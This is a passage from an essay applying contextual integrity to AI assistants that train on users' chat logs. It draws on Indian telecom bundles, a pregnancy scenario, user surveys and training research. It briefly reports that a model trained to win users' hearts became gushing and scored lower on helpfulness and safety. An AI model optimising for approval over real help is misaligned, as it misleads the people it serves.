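Software can check most of the formula from records, but it can't check the purpose. Datta and colleagues leave the purpose to a human auditor, and their system treats it as "unknown" until the auditor decides. A promise to use chats only to "improve the service" is equally hard for an outsider to check.

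### How Nissenbaum judges a new practice

A formula can show whether a transfer breaks a rule, but not whether the rule is a good one. In *Privacy in Context* Nissenbaum sets out nine steps that cover both questions:

1. Describe the new practice as flows of information.
2. Identify the setting, and any narrower setting within it, such as a teaching hospital within health care.
3. Identify the subjects, senders and recipients.
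4. Identify the transmission principles.
5. Find the established norms and note where the practice departs from them.
6. If it does depart from them, treat it as a provisional violation.
7. Consider the harms and the effects on freedom, power and fairness.
8. Consider how the practice affects the purposes of the setting.
9. Recommend for or against it.

Established norms therefore have the benefit of the doubt, but a new practice can overcome it if someone shows that it is morally better.

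### A worry about a pregnancy

Suppose a Jio customer has claimed Google AI Pro and left Gemini's Keep Activity setting on. One evening she tells Gemini that she is eight weeks pregnant and has been bleeding lightly since the morning. She lost a pregnancy last year, which her husband's parents do not know about, and she starts a new job in three weeks. She asks whether she needs to go to hospital tonight and whether she has to tell her new employer. Gemini lists the symptoms that would make a hospital visit urgent, advises her to see a doctor soon in any case, and explains what employers can usually ask.

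The table shows five possible flows for her message. The first is the one she has in mind as she types, and bold marks each parameter that differs from it.

| Flow | Sender | Recipient | Subject | Information type | Transmission principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To the model that answers | The customer | Google | She, her husband, his parents | Symptoms, a miscarriage, a new job | Google needs it to answer her |
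| To human reviewers | **Google** | **A reviewer, perhaps at a contractor** | The same people, without her account name | The same | **Google wants to check the reply** |
| Into training | **Google** | Google | The same people | The same, perhaps filtered | **Google wants a better model** |
| From the trained model to strangers | **Google, through the new model** | **Anyone who uses it** | **Usually nobody in particular** | **General patterns; very rarely, her words** | **Someone types a request** |
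| Between Jio and Google | **Either company** | **The other company** | **She alone, as a subscriber** | **Whether she still qualifies** | **The companies' agreement** |

The flow between Jio and Google differs in every column, yet it is the least troubling, because people expect a phone company to confirm that they qualify for an offer. Hardly anyone would find it normal for Google to tell Jio about the pregnancy. Judging a flow therefore requires comparing it with a norm, not just counting the differences.

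Training differs in only two columns. Google already holds the message, and copying it into a training set doesn't give it to another company. Google's use of the message changes, and the transmission principle is the only one of the five parameters that can cover use. Anupam Datta, one of the computer scientists who helped formalize contextual integrity, urged Nissenbaum to add a parameter for use. In 2019 Nissenbaum wrote that she was increasingly persuaded, because a company can get data by taking over another company even when rules restrict or forbid a transfer between the two. In a column for use, the first row would read "answering her" and the third "building later models", which would make it hard to treat them as one flow.

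*What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) argues that training a public model on data that people did not intend to be so public violates the expectations under which they shared it. This is plainly right if a model repeats the woman's words to a stranger, though a model is unlikely to memorise something she typed once. The claim is less clearly right if the model only becomes slightly better at explaining bleeding in early pregnancy, because the information strangers then receive is not about her.

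### Which setting does an assistant belong to?

Step two is the hardest to apply to an assistant, because the verdict on training depends on it. Nissenbaum denies that the internet is a separate setting with a single set of rules. She argues that a bank has the same duties on its website as at the counter, and that when an online activity has no offline counterpart, people should look for the activity with the closest purpose. For an assistant, several activities could fit that description.

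The woman might have asked a clinic the same question about bleeding. Clinics learn from their patients when students attend examinations and staff review cases for mistakes, but everyone who learns this way owes the patient confidentiality. A model trained on her message serves the general public, and a contractor who reads it has no professional relationship with her. Default training and contractor review both violate a clinic's norms.

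Nissenbaum compares search engines to libraries because people use both for research and intellectual exploration. Many public libraries promptly delete borrowing records so that nobody can later leak, demand or sell them. Google's default of keeping Gemini chats for 18 months would break that norm even if Google never trained on them.

The norms of friendship would be more lenient. Someone who once helped a friend through a miscarriage may draw on that memory years later to comfort somebody else, without saying whose experience it was, and most people would think this kind. By this standard, training that retains only general patterns from her message looks acceptable, while showing the message to a reviewer looks like a breach of confidence. The comparison is imperfect, however, because friends confide in each other and Google tells her nothing comparable about itself.

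Training on conversation logs is less objectionable if an assistant is simply a newer search engine, because search companies have long used queries and clicks to improve their results. The same is true if it is like a shop, since customers expect shops to study their purchases when deciding what to stock. Google could support the shop comparison by pointing to the user's subscription, which came with a purchase from Jio. But Nissenbaum, following the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, argues that payment alone does not put an activity under market norms. A private hospital charges its patients but still has a hospital's duties to them. Nissenbaum would also object to treating search companies' practices as the norm for search, because she argued for library norms in order to criticise those practices.

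The comparison can also work against the customer. Diamantis, a law professor, describes in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* (2025) having to show a driving licence to get a child a library card. Diamantis reasons that if Google is like a library, it could demand identification before every search. In any case, Google would describe its users as consumers, and advertisers would describe them differently again.

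Most logs contain all these settings. The woman's message includes a medical question, a family secret and a question about employment, and her next one may be about a spreadsheet. A provider could sort messages by setting and train only on the harmless ones, perhaps using a language model to sort them, but that would be fragile. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025) report in *Position*, a critique of research on privacy in language models, that the models' answers about whether a flow is appropriate change with the wording of the question and the order of the options.

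Nissenbaum also argues that a company that calls its website a bank or a university invites people to judge it as one. Google and its rivals call their products assistants. A human personal assistant hears about an employer's health, family and money, learns from all of it, and is expected to keep it private. This is probably the best comparison for a mixed log. By this comparison, the provider may use what the woman writes to serve her better, for instance through memory, but not to build a product for other people.

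### Judging training against the purposes of the setting

If a conversational AI is compared to a clinic, library or personal assistant, training on its logs by default provisionally violates contextual integrity. Steps seven and eight of Nissenbaum's heuristic, which evaluate whether the practice is justified anyway, therefore matter. Nissenbaum divides this evaluation into three layers: the interests of the people affected, general ethical and political values, and the purposes of the setting.

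Many people could gain from training. A model that has learned from thousands of frightened questions about early pregnancy may answer later ones better, including in Indian languages with little medical text online, and some of the women asking may live far from a doctor. Google gains too. The woman whose conversation is used bears a small risk of exposure that she probably doesn't know about, and her husband and his parents bear some of that risk without having used Gemini.

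The benefits of training matter more under contextual integrity than they would if privacy meant secrecy. Nissenbaum objects to trading privacy against usefulness, because a useful flow of information may also be an appropriate one, and an appropriate flow doesn't violate privacy. She gives the example of doctors who must report certain diseases to public health officials. This departs from strict confidentiality, but it is acceptable because it serves health care's own purpose of preventing illness. A provider could defend training on health questions in the same way.

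The parallel is only partial. Doctors report particular diseases to officials who need the information to stop an outbreak, while default training sends whole conversations into a model that will also write advertising copy and computer code. Fairness also counts against default training, since the same companies don't train on business customers' conversations unless those customers agree.

Training on conversation logs could also undermine the purposes of the setting. Nissenbaum argues that patients who fear their information will reach the wrong people may lie to doctors or stay away, which harms their health and sometimes other people's. If the woman suspected that a contractor might read her message, she might leave out last year's miscarriage, and Gemini's advice would be based on an incomplete history. It is uncertain how often people withhold information from assistants for this reason.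 Many people do tell them about health problems, but perhaps only because they don't know what happens to the conversations.

On balance, contextual integrity gives reasonable support to training that serves the purpose for which people wrote, such as using health questions to improve health answers, if nobody outside that purpose reads the messages. It gives little support to collecting all messages by default to train any later model. The objection to training on messages about spreadsheets is weak under almost any comparison.

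### Where consent fits

Consent is one possible transmission principle, so its importance depends on the norm. A doctor reports a case of tuberculosis without asking the patient first. An assistant also doesn't need a separate agreement to show a helpline number to someone who writes about suicide, because the information stays where she sent it and is used to help her. Some flows in the table can therefore be appropriate even if the user never clicked to agree to them.

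Valid consent would not resolve every objection either. If Google plainly asked the woman whether it could train on her conversations and she said yes, that would change the transmission principle of the training flow and remove much of the objection to it. It would not change the recipient of the review flow, and it would not cover her husband, whose loss she has also described. Nissenbaum mentions Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that obtained Facebook users' data without their consent. People were angry about that, but also that such a firm had the data at all. American ChatGPT users may give consent more weight than Nissenbaum does, since *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) found that consent affected their judgements but the recipient did not.

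Nissenbaum also doubts that companies can obtain informed consent online, because of what she calls the transparency paradox. A notice that covers every flow, condition and exception is usually too long for people to read or understand, while a short one leaves out details that would affect their decision, such as who the business partners are and what they have promised.

The paradox limits what a notice beside Airtel's "Claim Now" button, where there is none now, could achieve. "Perplexity may use your conversations to train AI" would fit on the screen, but it omits the fact that opting out later does not remove conversations already collected. That fact would be easy to add, but also explaining how long the company keeps conversations, which outside firms receive them and what happens if another company buys Perplexity would soon produce the kind of policy that people skip.

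Still, the paradox is weaker here than in Nissenbaum's main example, online advertising. A list of advertising servers from April 2011 had 2,766 entries, and she thought only a handful of experts could work out where the data went. It is easier to describe a provider that trains on its own customers' conversations, and most people would care mainly about a few facts, above all that training happens and cannot be undone. Nissenbaum says the paradox disappears in rare cases, such as a service that shares nothing and destroys the data after each session. A provider that never trained on conversations and deleted them promptly could also tell customers everything important in two sentences.

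Defenders of consent could reply that few people call surgery illegitimate, even though patients barely understand the forms they sign. Nissenbaum answers that patients sign because they trust a system that goes well beyond the form. Doctors train for years, licensing boards can strike them off, colleagues check their work, and the profession has a code. The woman who claims a free subscription has no comparable system to rely on, so her consent rests on a single tap. The companies' internal controls and the new data protection authorities may eventually provide one, though Nissenbaum warns that such institutions can take decades to develop.

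### What one person's log reveals about another

Even when people consent carefully, a few people's disclosures can expose many others. Solon Barocas and Nissenbaum called this the "tyranny of the minority" in 2014. If some people reveal a sensitive fact along with ordinary details about themselves, a company can learn which details go with the fact. It can then infer the fact about anyone whose details match, including people who chose to keep it private.

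The American retailer Target used data from women who had willingly disclosed their pregnancies to estimate whether other shoppers, who had not told Target, were pregnant. Its analysts studied the purchases of women who had signed up for its baby-shower registry and found about 25 products, including unscented lotion and certain supplements, that together indicated a pregnancy.

Conversation logs could work in the same way. Many women will tell Gemini that they are pregnant and ask in the same week about nausea, folic acid and soft cheese. Another customer, who has opted out of training, may ask about nausea and cheese without mentioning a pregnancy. Her opt-out keeps her words out of the training data, but a model trained on the other women's logs could still guess that she is pregnant. Zaman and Garimella's test showed that ordinary models can already make guesses of this kind. A model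 could have this ability even if the provider did not intend it.

This weakens the case for treating training as each customer's private choice. One woman's refusal barely changes what the model can infer about her, while agreeing slightly affects people she has never met. The objection is limited, though, because the inference does harm only if somebody uses it, and a company that trains a model to answer questions and never profiles its customers is not using it as Target did.

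Nissenbaum rejects the assumption, which many companies make, that legitimately holding small facts entitles them to use whatever they can infer from those facts. If customers expect a company to know about a pregnancy only when they mention it, inferring one is a provisional violation, even if the company properly recorded every purchase it used. She suggests that the stricter norm may have to apply to the smaller facts too, so that a record of vitamin purchases deserves some of the protection that a pregnancy does.

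She concedes that this reasoning fails for data with no meaning of its own, such as mouse clicks, because no norm governs who may receive them. Parts of a log, such as the exact time of each message, are close to this kind of data. A model's weights raise a similar difficulty, because the woman's message had a subject and an information type, but the tiny adjustments it causes in billions of numbers have neither.

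### Objections and replies

Some critics say the theory resists change too much, and others say it resists change too little. *Privacy in Context* partly concedes the first charge, since a theory that checks every practice against existing norms is "inherently conservative". AI assistants are new, so almost anything a provider does with their logs could look like a violation. Nissenbaum replies that existing norms have only a presumption in their favour, because they usually represent a compromise many people have reached over time. She accepts that some represent the interests of the powerful instead, and hopes the theory's later steps will expose those norms.

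That reply may not cover assistants, because they may have no settled norms to presume in favour of. Jio's customers had never before had a conversation partner that answered medical questions and belonged to an advertising company. In 2011 Nissenbaum advised starting from the purposes of an activity and working back to the norms that would serve them. For example, a politician's website that invites comments needs rules that let people speak frankly. In 2019 she added that an analyst can judge a practice without finding an older counterpart, by describing its information flows and considering the interests, values and purposes involved. Reasoning from purposes works fairly well for the pregnancy question, because everyone can agree that its purpose is to get sound advice, which depends on frankness. It works less well for a whole log, which has no single purpose.

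Diamantis makes the opposite charge. If courts adopted the theory, they would condemn a sudden change in how companies use data, which provokes protest, but protect a gradual change that went unnoticed until people expected it. Diamantis adds that a company that loses in court can change its practice slightly and try again, while a customer who loses has little chance of reversing the result, because the practice soon becomes normal.

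Assistants may already show this pattern. Anthropic dropped its earlier policy in 2025 and now trains on consumer chats by default, as its large American rivals do. If the whole industry continues this for ten years, a judge could reasonably find that people who use assistants expect their chats to be used for training. Nissenbaum admitted in 2010 that the framework seemed not to protect against such slow shifts. Her best defence is the last layer of the evaluation, because the purpose of medical advice stays the same when companies' habits change. But an analyst would have to apply that layer even where no norm appears to be broken.

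Diamantis also argues that the theory is too vague to constrain a judge. It requires weighing autonomy, fairness, efficiency, security and other values without ranking them, and the sociologist James Rule has likewise doubted that conscientious analysts would reach the same conclusion from the same facts. Vague standards tend to favour whoever can afford better lawyers. This is a serious problem for a legal test. The comparisons above, from the clinic to the personal assistant, illustrate it because they lead to different verdicts on the same message. But rules that depend on consent give clear answers partly because they ignore all but one column of the table. Diamantis does not claim that any rival theory is better, and suggests that this one might improve if it adopted one party's view of the setting. Adopting the customer's view would rule out the shop as the setting for the woman's question,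 since she was not shopping when she asked it.

Researchers who study language models have mostly avoided these difficulties by using only part of the theory. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu examined nine papers that applied contextual integrity to language models. Seven described information flows with all five parameters, but only one treated privacy as appropriate flow in Nissenbaum's sense, and none assessed whether the norms it used were legitimate. Several used laws as their norms, and others used survey answers. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu object that photographing a stranger on a train may be legal and still violate privacy. They treat surveys of people's preferences as only a starting point, because a norm can serve the greater good while going against the interests of a few. In *A Roadmap for Applying the Contextual Integrity Framework in Qualitative Privacy Research*, Kumar, Zimmer and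 Vitak (2024) found that research on how people use computers also rarely evaluates the flows it identifies.

One of the nine papers, *Protecting Users From Themselves* (Ngong, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025), shows why the omission matters. It presents a tool that runs on the user's own device and rewrites each message before it reaches the assistant, removing details that the request does not need. About 76 per cent of the people who evaluated it preferred the rewritten messages. For the pregnant woman, it would probably remove the remark about her husband's parents, which is an improvement. It would have to keep the pregnancy, the bleeding and the earlier miscarriage, because the answer depends on them, and Google could then train on all three. The tool therefore does not address the objection to training, which concerns what the company does with the facts she needed to send.

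Shvartzshnaider and Duddu accept that such work is useful and ask only that researchers not present it as a full application of the theory. They propose that researchers, officials, industry and other experts deliberate about which flows are acceptable. That would be slower than a survey or a reading of the law, and the companies with the most at stake would take part. None of the nine papers completed the analysis, which may also support Diamantis. If specialists keep leaving the test unfinished, a judge would find it difficult to apply, and a customer deciding whether to tap "Claim Now" would find it even harder.

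## Which uses of their conversations do people find acceptable?

Applying contextual integrity to an assistant requires knowing what its users consider normal, and assistants are too new for anyone to be sure. Researchers can investigate by describing a flow of information to users and asking whether it seems right. In 2025, Tran and colleagues did this with 300 American adults who used ChatGPT at least once a month. Each person read 30 short scenarios in which an organisation had received their ChatGPT conversations, then rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they agreed that this was appropriate and how much it would concern them. This produced 9,000 ratings on each question.

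Each scenario filled the same template with seven randomly chosen details. The table shows how much each detail changed the appropriateness rating compared with a reference scenario. In that scenario, an American hospital receives all of the person's conversations to improve people's experience of AI, after asking for consent, anonymising the conversations and removing identifying details.

| Detail | Options | Largest change in the rating |
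|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Hospital, big tech company, insurer, government agency, charitable foundation, two kinds of university researcher | 1.3 points (could be chance) |
| Location | United States, European Union, China | None detected |
| Purpose | Eight, including training future AI models, personalising advertising, assessing mental health and fighting terrorism | 1.4 points (could be chance) |
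| Conversations | All, or only those about work, relationships, health, or legal and ethical questions | 1.5 points (could be chance) |
| Consent | Asked in advance, only informed, not informed | 4.2 points lower if not informed |
| Anonymity | Anonymised or not | 1.4 points lower if not |
| Identifying details | Removed or not | 2.0 points lower if not |

The average appropriateness rating was 37.6, well below the neutral point of 50, and the average concern rating was 67.3. The reference scenario scored 41.4 and would score about 34 without its three safeguards. The safeguards therefore made sharing slightly less objectionable, but not acceptable to the average person. Training future AI models scored almost the same as personalised advertising and as studying the risks of AI to society.

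People gave lower ratings when nobody had told them about the collection, but they gave almost identical ratings whether they were told about it or asked for consent. A provider could cite this in favour of a well-announced opt-out, though Airtel's steps for claiming the subscription don't include one.

The paper's smaller results are less reliable because it contains mistakes. Its figures for location and appropriateness repeat two of the rows for recipients, and its text contradicts its table on whether removing identifying details affected appropriateness.

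### Trading chats for a subscription

Tran and colleagues also asked people whether they would give chatbots access to four kinds of data, first in return for more personalised replies and then in return for a premium subscription worth $200 a month. The question is close to the bargain critics see in bundles. Answers were again on a scale where 50 is neutral.

| Data | For more personalised replies | For the $200 subscription |
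|---|---|---|
| Chatbot history | 62.9 | 61.1 |
| Search history | 34.9 | 36.8 |
| Phone or computer data and apps | 21.4 | 26.7 |
| Email | 16.6 | 24.7 |

Tran and colleagues write in their abstract that users "uniformly rejected" sharing personal data for better services, even for the subscription. That describes the average responses for the three kinds of data the abstract lists (search history, email and device access), but on average people agreed to give their chat history.

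This is the best evidence so far that customers might knowingly accept a free assistant in return for their conversations. The subscription in the question was worth about twelve times as much as Perplexity Pro. But people were just as willing to give their chat history for more personalised replies, so the subscription's value may not have mattered much.

People also share their logs in practice. Karnam and colleagues collected 300 ChatGPT histories with explicit consent and paid $5 for each. The study included only people who agreed to share, and they gave their data once to university researchers, so it doesn't show how many phone customers would do the same.

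The wording of Tran and colleagues' question also limits what providers can conclude. ChatGPT already has its users' chat history, so some people may have thought they were agreeing to better memory, not to training or to contractors reading their chats. The answers varied widely, so many people must have refused. The researchers added these questions after preregistering the study, and they caution that this makes the results more tentative. Most importantly, the question stated the exchange openly, unlike Airtel's offer.

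Jio's offer also puts Gemini inside Gmail, but people in the survey, on average, rejected giving a chatbot access to their email even for $200 a month. Jio's customers may feel differently. The respondents all lived in the United States, 72 per cent had free ChatGPT accounts, and men, Democrats and graduates were overrepresented. None took part as customers of a bundle.

### Why the recipient and the purpose made no difference

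Contextual integrity predicts that people will care who receives their information and why. Tran and colleagues had also expected insurers and big technology companies to score worse than hospitals. They suggest that when a technology is new, people judge it by familiar safeguards such as consent and anonymity. But they acknowledge that people may make distinctions the study's scenarios did not capture.

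The way the scenarios were put together is a more likely explanation than chance. The estimates were precise enough that a difference between two purposes as large as the effect of not informing people would probably have shown up. *PrivacySIM* (2026), which tests whether language models can predict people's answers to privacy surveys, reprints one scenario in which an American technology company receives all of someone's conversations to fight terrorism. Other combinations would have had a charitable foundation personalising advertisements, or a hospital in China predicting human behaviour. Readers may have stopped taking the recipient and purpose seriously.

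Random combinations also make it hard to test the theory's prediction that the details have to fit together. People may accept a hospital using health conversations to assess someone's mental health but object to an insurer doing the same. Hospitals and insurers could still receive similar ratings when averaged over all the other details. The template allowed 10,080 different scenarios, more than the number of judgments on each question, and the researchers say they could not examine such combinations without a greater risk of false findings.

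The scenarios also left out the most important case for training, in which OpenAI trains its next model on chats it already holds. In all of them, somebody had passed the conversations to another organisation. The low rating for "training future AI models" therefore applies to training by somebody else, although some people may have taken "a big tech company" to mean OpenAI.

Surveys that ask about training directly give mixed answers. DuckDuckGo found that 58 per cent of American adults were uncomfortable with how AI companies train on their conversations, and 30 per cent were very uncomfortable. According to PPC Land, the company used quotas to match the population by age, gender and region, but did not weight the results. In the British survey by Malki and colleagues, most respondents had little or no concern. However, that survey included only regular users of assistants, while the American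 sample also included people who did not use them regularly.

Another possibility is that many people reject any sharing of their conversations, whoever receives them. Given the low average rating, some must, but ratings varied widely and were still lower when safeguards were missing. Participants may also have read too quickly. When Tran and colleagues required at least five seconds per scenario in a pilot, the survey took notably longer and people liked it less, so the researchers dropped the rule. Many people had evidently been spending less than five seconds on each scenario. Hurried readers would notice the safeguards more easily because each had its own short sentence, while the recipient, location and purpose were all in one long opening sentence.

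Other answers in the same survey suggest that people do care about purpose. They were close to neutral about companies using their chat history to improve search results (47.7) or product recommendations (46.9), and clearly against its use for content moderation on their social media (32.6) or to make their posts more popular (26.6). With the 62.9 for personalised replies, these answers span 36 points, compared with less than two for the purposes in the scenarios. People were apparently more willing to allow a use when they benefited from it in the assistant itself.

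A preference for procedure probably explains part of the result, but people don't value every safeguard equally. In *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, people were more willing to use a chatbot that let them delete conversations than one that let them opt out of having their conversations used for training. Of those shown the deletion control, 46 per cent had used it in an emotional conversation, while only 14 per cent of those shown the opt-out had used it in one. People may prefer deletion because they know what it is supposed to do.

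### Reactions to inferences from their own chats

Invented scenarios leave people guessing about what their conversations contain. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* by showing 18 regular ChatGPT users in the United States what a model could infer from their own chat histories. For example, a model could infer that someone who asks for help with an email requesting sick leave may have a health problem and a difficult manager.

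The researchers' software analysed up to 100 of each person's recent conversations. One model extracted facts from the messages, and a second inferred things the person had not stated, in six categories: identity, personality, interests, behaviour, relationships and goals. Participants browsed the inferences and picked one from each category, and the software added the most sensitive of the rest. Participants rated 215 inferences on scales from 1 to 5.

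Most participants were more curious than upset about the software's inferences. Their average comfort rating was 4.0, and they considered 77 per cent of the inferences accurate, but 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one. Inferences that people found intrusive averaged 3.2 for comfort when they had expected them and 1.7 when they were surprised. From one woman's messages about her coursework and caring for someone, the software inferred that she perseveres under strain. She was startled by this and by how much she had shared with OpenAI.

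Mistakes also caused discomfort. One participant had pasted a job advertisement into ChatGPT, and the software treated a detail from it as a fact about that person. Another had brainstormed for a course on acting for business and found a personal interest in acting on the list. Participants often objected to lasting conclusions about them drawn from text they had entered only to get a task done. Most of what a small business owner types into an assistant is text of this kind.

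Unlike participants in the scenario study, people here distinguished sharply between recipients. They rated their comfort at 3.75 if the AI platform used an inference to improve future conversations with them, 2.58 if advertisers used it to choose advertisements, and 2.34 if outside tools used it to act on their behalf. Even the nine participants with the strongest general privacy concerns rated their comfort with the platform's use at 3.56. One said that by choosing to use the service they had "consented and signed away that violation". For all three recipients, comfort was lowest when the inference was about relationships, falling to 3.11 for the platform.

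Converted to a scale from 0 to 100, the platform's average is about 69 and the advertisers' about 40. Tran and colleagues' participants rated sharing their chat history with a chatbot for better replies at 62.9, and scenarios in which other organisations had it at 37.6. The questions were different, so the match could be a coincidence, but both sets of answers fit the idea that people care most about whether their information stays with a company they chose and is used to serve them. If so, people would find it less acceptable for contractors to read their chats. It would be hard to predict how they would judge training by the provider, because the log stays with the company but the new model serves everyone.

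Monteiro and colleagues did not settle that case. Their question about the platform was about improving conversations for the same user, not about training. They also paired each recipient with only one use, so we can't tell from their ratings whether people objected to advertisers having their conversations or to the conversations being used for advertising. Their 18 participants were mostly young and very familiar with AI.

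Averages can also hide people whose main concern is who receives their conversations. *I had nobody to turn to* (2026) examined why LGBTQ+ people do or don't ask chatbots for personal advice. Some who had not come out to family or friends found a chatbot more private than a person. Another participant feared that it was "hooked up to the government trying to track transgender people". Some became more worried when they realised that asking about a relationship could breach the other person's privacy.

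### Evidence from India

Nobody appears to have surveyed Airtel's or Jio's customers about training AI on their conversations. The closest evidence comes from discussions that Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran with Meta in October 2024 in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. The lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025) reports that nearly 900 people took part, and another 1,033 answered the same surveys without joining the discussions. Participants read briefing material, talked in small groups and put questions to experts. Serban, in *Deliberating AI in India*, reports that 271 Indians completed the survey after the discussions.

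Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* reports that forum participants were asked how AI agents, assistants that can carry out tasks, should remember a user's past actions and preferences. They favoured options that let users choose actively, rather than a default setting or being asked only once. The forum did not ask whether they wanted a choice about training too, but they probably would, since memory serves the user directly and training doesn't.

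Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* concludes that the public in these countries broadly supports "a vision for personalized AI", provided that transparency and user controls are in place. Meta sells such products, so it has an interest in reporting that support. A later forum on AI wearables, also run with Meta, brought together 250 Indians and 300 Americans. *Deliberative Democracy Lab Releases Findings on Public Attitudes Toward AI Wearables* reports that participants in both countries also strongly supported user control over data collection.

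In a survey reported by NDTV, about 73 per cent of Indian shoppers were similarly concerned about the safety of their data when they use AI to shop. This concern is general, so a phone company can infer little from it about whether its customers would accept AI training on their conversations.

### Can a majority's rating establish a norm?

If most customers said that training on their chats was fine, a provider might argue that such training had become the norm for assistants and no longer violated contextual integrity. Some researchers have derived norms from survey answers. *Crowdsourced, Actionable and Verifiable Contextual Informational Norms* (2016) asked 451 young Americans, all current or recent students, to judge flows of information in education, with details such as grades, teachers and consent. The researchers then turned the results into rules that software could check for consistency.

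The approach suits settings that their members understand well. Students know what teachers do with grades, but users of assistants know much less about training. Many wrongly believe that deleting their chats undoes it, so those users would be approving a practice that companies don't follow. Opinions also change as people learn more. After Stanford's discussions, fewer participants agreed that more proactive AI agents are intrusive.

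Before the 2016 researchers asked anyone, two of them also used their own judgment to remove flows that clearly made no sense. Tran and colleagues kept such flows in.

Researchers can also look at what organisations do instead of what people say. *Understanding Privacy Norms through Web Forms* (2024) infers norms from the personal information that popular websites request in their forms. Applied to assistants, this method would treat training on conversations by default as the norm simply because the large providers do it, which is the gradual drift that Diamantis warned about.

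Shvartzshnaider and Duddu accept surveys only as a starting point. They quote Nissenbaum's warning that norms may reflect "the oppressive victories of some interests over others", and a majority's preference can do the same. If most people are comfortable with training because they have little to hide, the risk falls mainly on those with more to hide, such as the person who feared government tracking. Some of it also falls on people whom customers describe in chats, such as a husband or father, and surveys of users leave them out.

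Surveys are more useful for testing claims about what people expect. If a provider defends training under European law by saying its customers could reasonably expect it, a good survey can show whether they do. The evidence so far doesn't show a settled expectation in either direction. Ratings in Tran and colleagues' study varied widely, and scenario details explained little of the variation, so much of it probably came from differences between people.

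Those differences are a reason not to train on conversations by default, even if people would accept it on average. If Airtel's customers resembled the Americans who, on average, would give their chat history for a subscription, Airtel and Perplexity would have good reason to offer that exchange openly and expect many people to accept. Perplexity instead trains on the conversations of everyone who leaves a setting alone, including customers who would have refused the exchange.

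## What could justify training on the logs besides one-time consent?

A customer who would refuse to trade her conversations for a subscription may still benefit when a provider trains on other people's. If this training makes assistants much better or safer, the benefit might justify some training even where consent is weak, as long as other rules limit the harm. The strength of this argument depends on how large the benefit is and how many people's conversations the training requires.

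### How much models gain from real conversations

Users often correct an assistant without intending to teach it. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, turned such corrections into training material. In their example, a user asks for a YES or NO answer to whether water is wet, the assistant replies "YES, water is wet", and the user objects. The researchers add the objection to the original question and measure how probable the model now finds each word of its first reply. Each word gets a score:

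```
score = log ( probability with the objection ÷ probability without it )
```

If the probability of "water" fell from 0.8 to 0.2, its score would be log(0.25), or about −1.4, and training would make the word less likely in similar replies. The method doesn't require ratings, so a company could apply it to ordinary logs.

The researchers trained four small open models on 14,000 real conversations. One, Qwen3-8B, rose from 83.9 to 85.0 on a test of following instructions and from 49.3 to 51.9 on a test of general helpfulness. A smaller version gained 8 points on helpfulness but lost about one point on mathematics and coding, and the other two models improved by less than 2 points on every test. These gains are modest, and larger models might gain more or less.

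The conversations came from WildChat, a public collection of a million chats that researchers built by offering free access to OpenAI's models to people who agreed to share what they wrote. A provider could match the size of the training set with one volunteered conversation each from fewer than one in a thousand of the people who used Perplexity in India in October 2025.

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a larger system on live users at Meta. Users of Meta's assistant can put a heart on a reply, and do so about once in a thousand messages. The researchers trained one model to predict hearts from a million examples, then trained versions of the assistant's model to get more hearts. The version with a moderate emphasis on hearts received 9.7 per cent more than the baseline, and the version with a strong emphasis received 28 per cent more.

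Helpfulness and safety scores fell in both versions, although the researchers thought the moderate one struck a healthy balance. The tone became more "bubbly", and too much emphasis on hearts could produce a model that kept signing off with "Bye! Sending Love!" Logs show what people enjoy, which sometimes differs from what helps them.

*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) makes a more ambitious case, predicting major gains if a model keeps learning from its users after release. Its method draws on each person's long-term conversation history, so the promised benefit depends on the long, personal logs that raise the most concern.

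Safety monitoring is a separate benefit. Anthropic credits its analysis of Claude conversations with improving its safety measures. A provider has to examine conversations to find scams or abuse, but it does not have to train its next assistant on all of them. A customer could reasonably accept the monitoring and refuse the training.

### The case for India

Analysts have been more open than the companies about the value of Indian users' data. Tarun Pathak of Counterpoint Research told the BBC that the more "unique, first-hand data" companies gather, the better their models become (*Why tech giants are offering premium AI tools to millions of Indians for free*, 2025). OpenAI, Google and Perplexity did not respond to the BBC's questions. An analyst at the research firm TechArc told Outlook Business that most AI companies currently want detailed data about Indian users more than immediate revenue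 (*AI Giants' India Push*).

In its Economic Survey for 2025–26 (chapter *Evolution of the AI Ecosystem in India*), the Finance Ministry also expects companies to run short of text they can collect from the web and to look for new human writing, which India has in great quantity and variety.

Chat logs could supply training text in languages that have little written text online. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* reports that more than half of active users now write mainly in a language other than English. But Indian logs may contain less of this text than you would expect from their number. Anthropic found that 45.2 per cent of Claude tasks in India relate to software occupations, the highest share of any country, and much of that work is probably in English.

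The tailor in Nagpur is more likely than a programmer in Bengaluru to write in Marathi or Hindi. Bundles reach people like her, so the language argument for training on the logs applies most to the customers whose consent is weakest.

Developers have other sources of data for these languages. *IndicTalk* (2026) offers about 1.3 million artificial conversations in nine Indian languages mixed with English, generated from news events and invented characters. For a chatbot in Hinglish, the everyday mixture of Hindi and English, *Sample-Efficient Language Model for Hinglish Conversational AI* (2025) found that carefully selected data worked better than larger, messier collections. The chatbot still performed poorly on very colloquial and regional Hinglish, where real conversations would probably help most. The Economic Survey warns that training on synthetic data makes models worse, though the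 research it cites concerned models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier ones.

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how much an assistant improves in an Indian language when its provider trains on Indian users' chats. An improvement is plausible, but it would be a stronger reason to collect a good sample of conversations than to collect everyone's by default.

### Asking separately

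The simplest change would be to ask customers about training on the screen where they claim the offer, and to leave it off unless they say yes, instead of treating silence as agreement. They would then learn about the training before it started and could decide on it separately from the offer.

A provider could also wait to ask her permission until she first writes something sensitive, such as her father's blood sugar readings. She would then know what kind of information she was deciding about. But software would have to scan her messages for sensitive content, and people who are asked too often start dismissing the requests unread.

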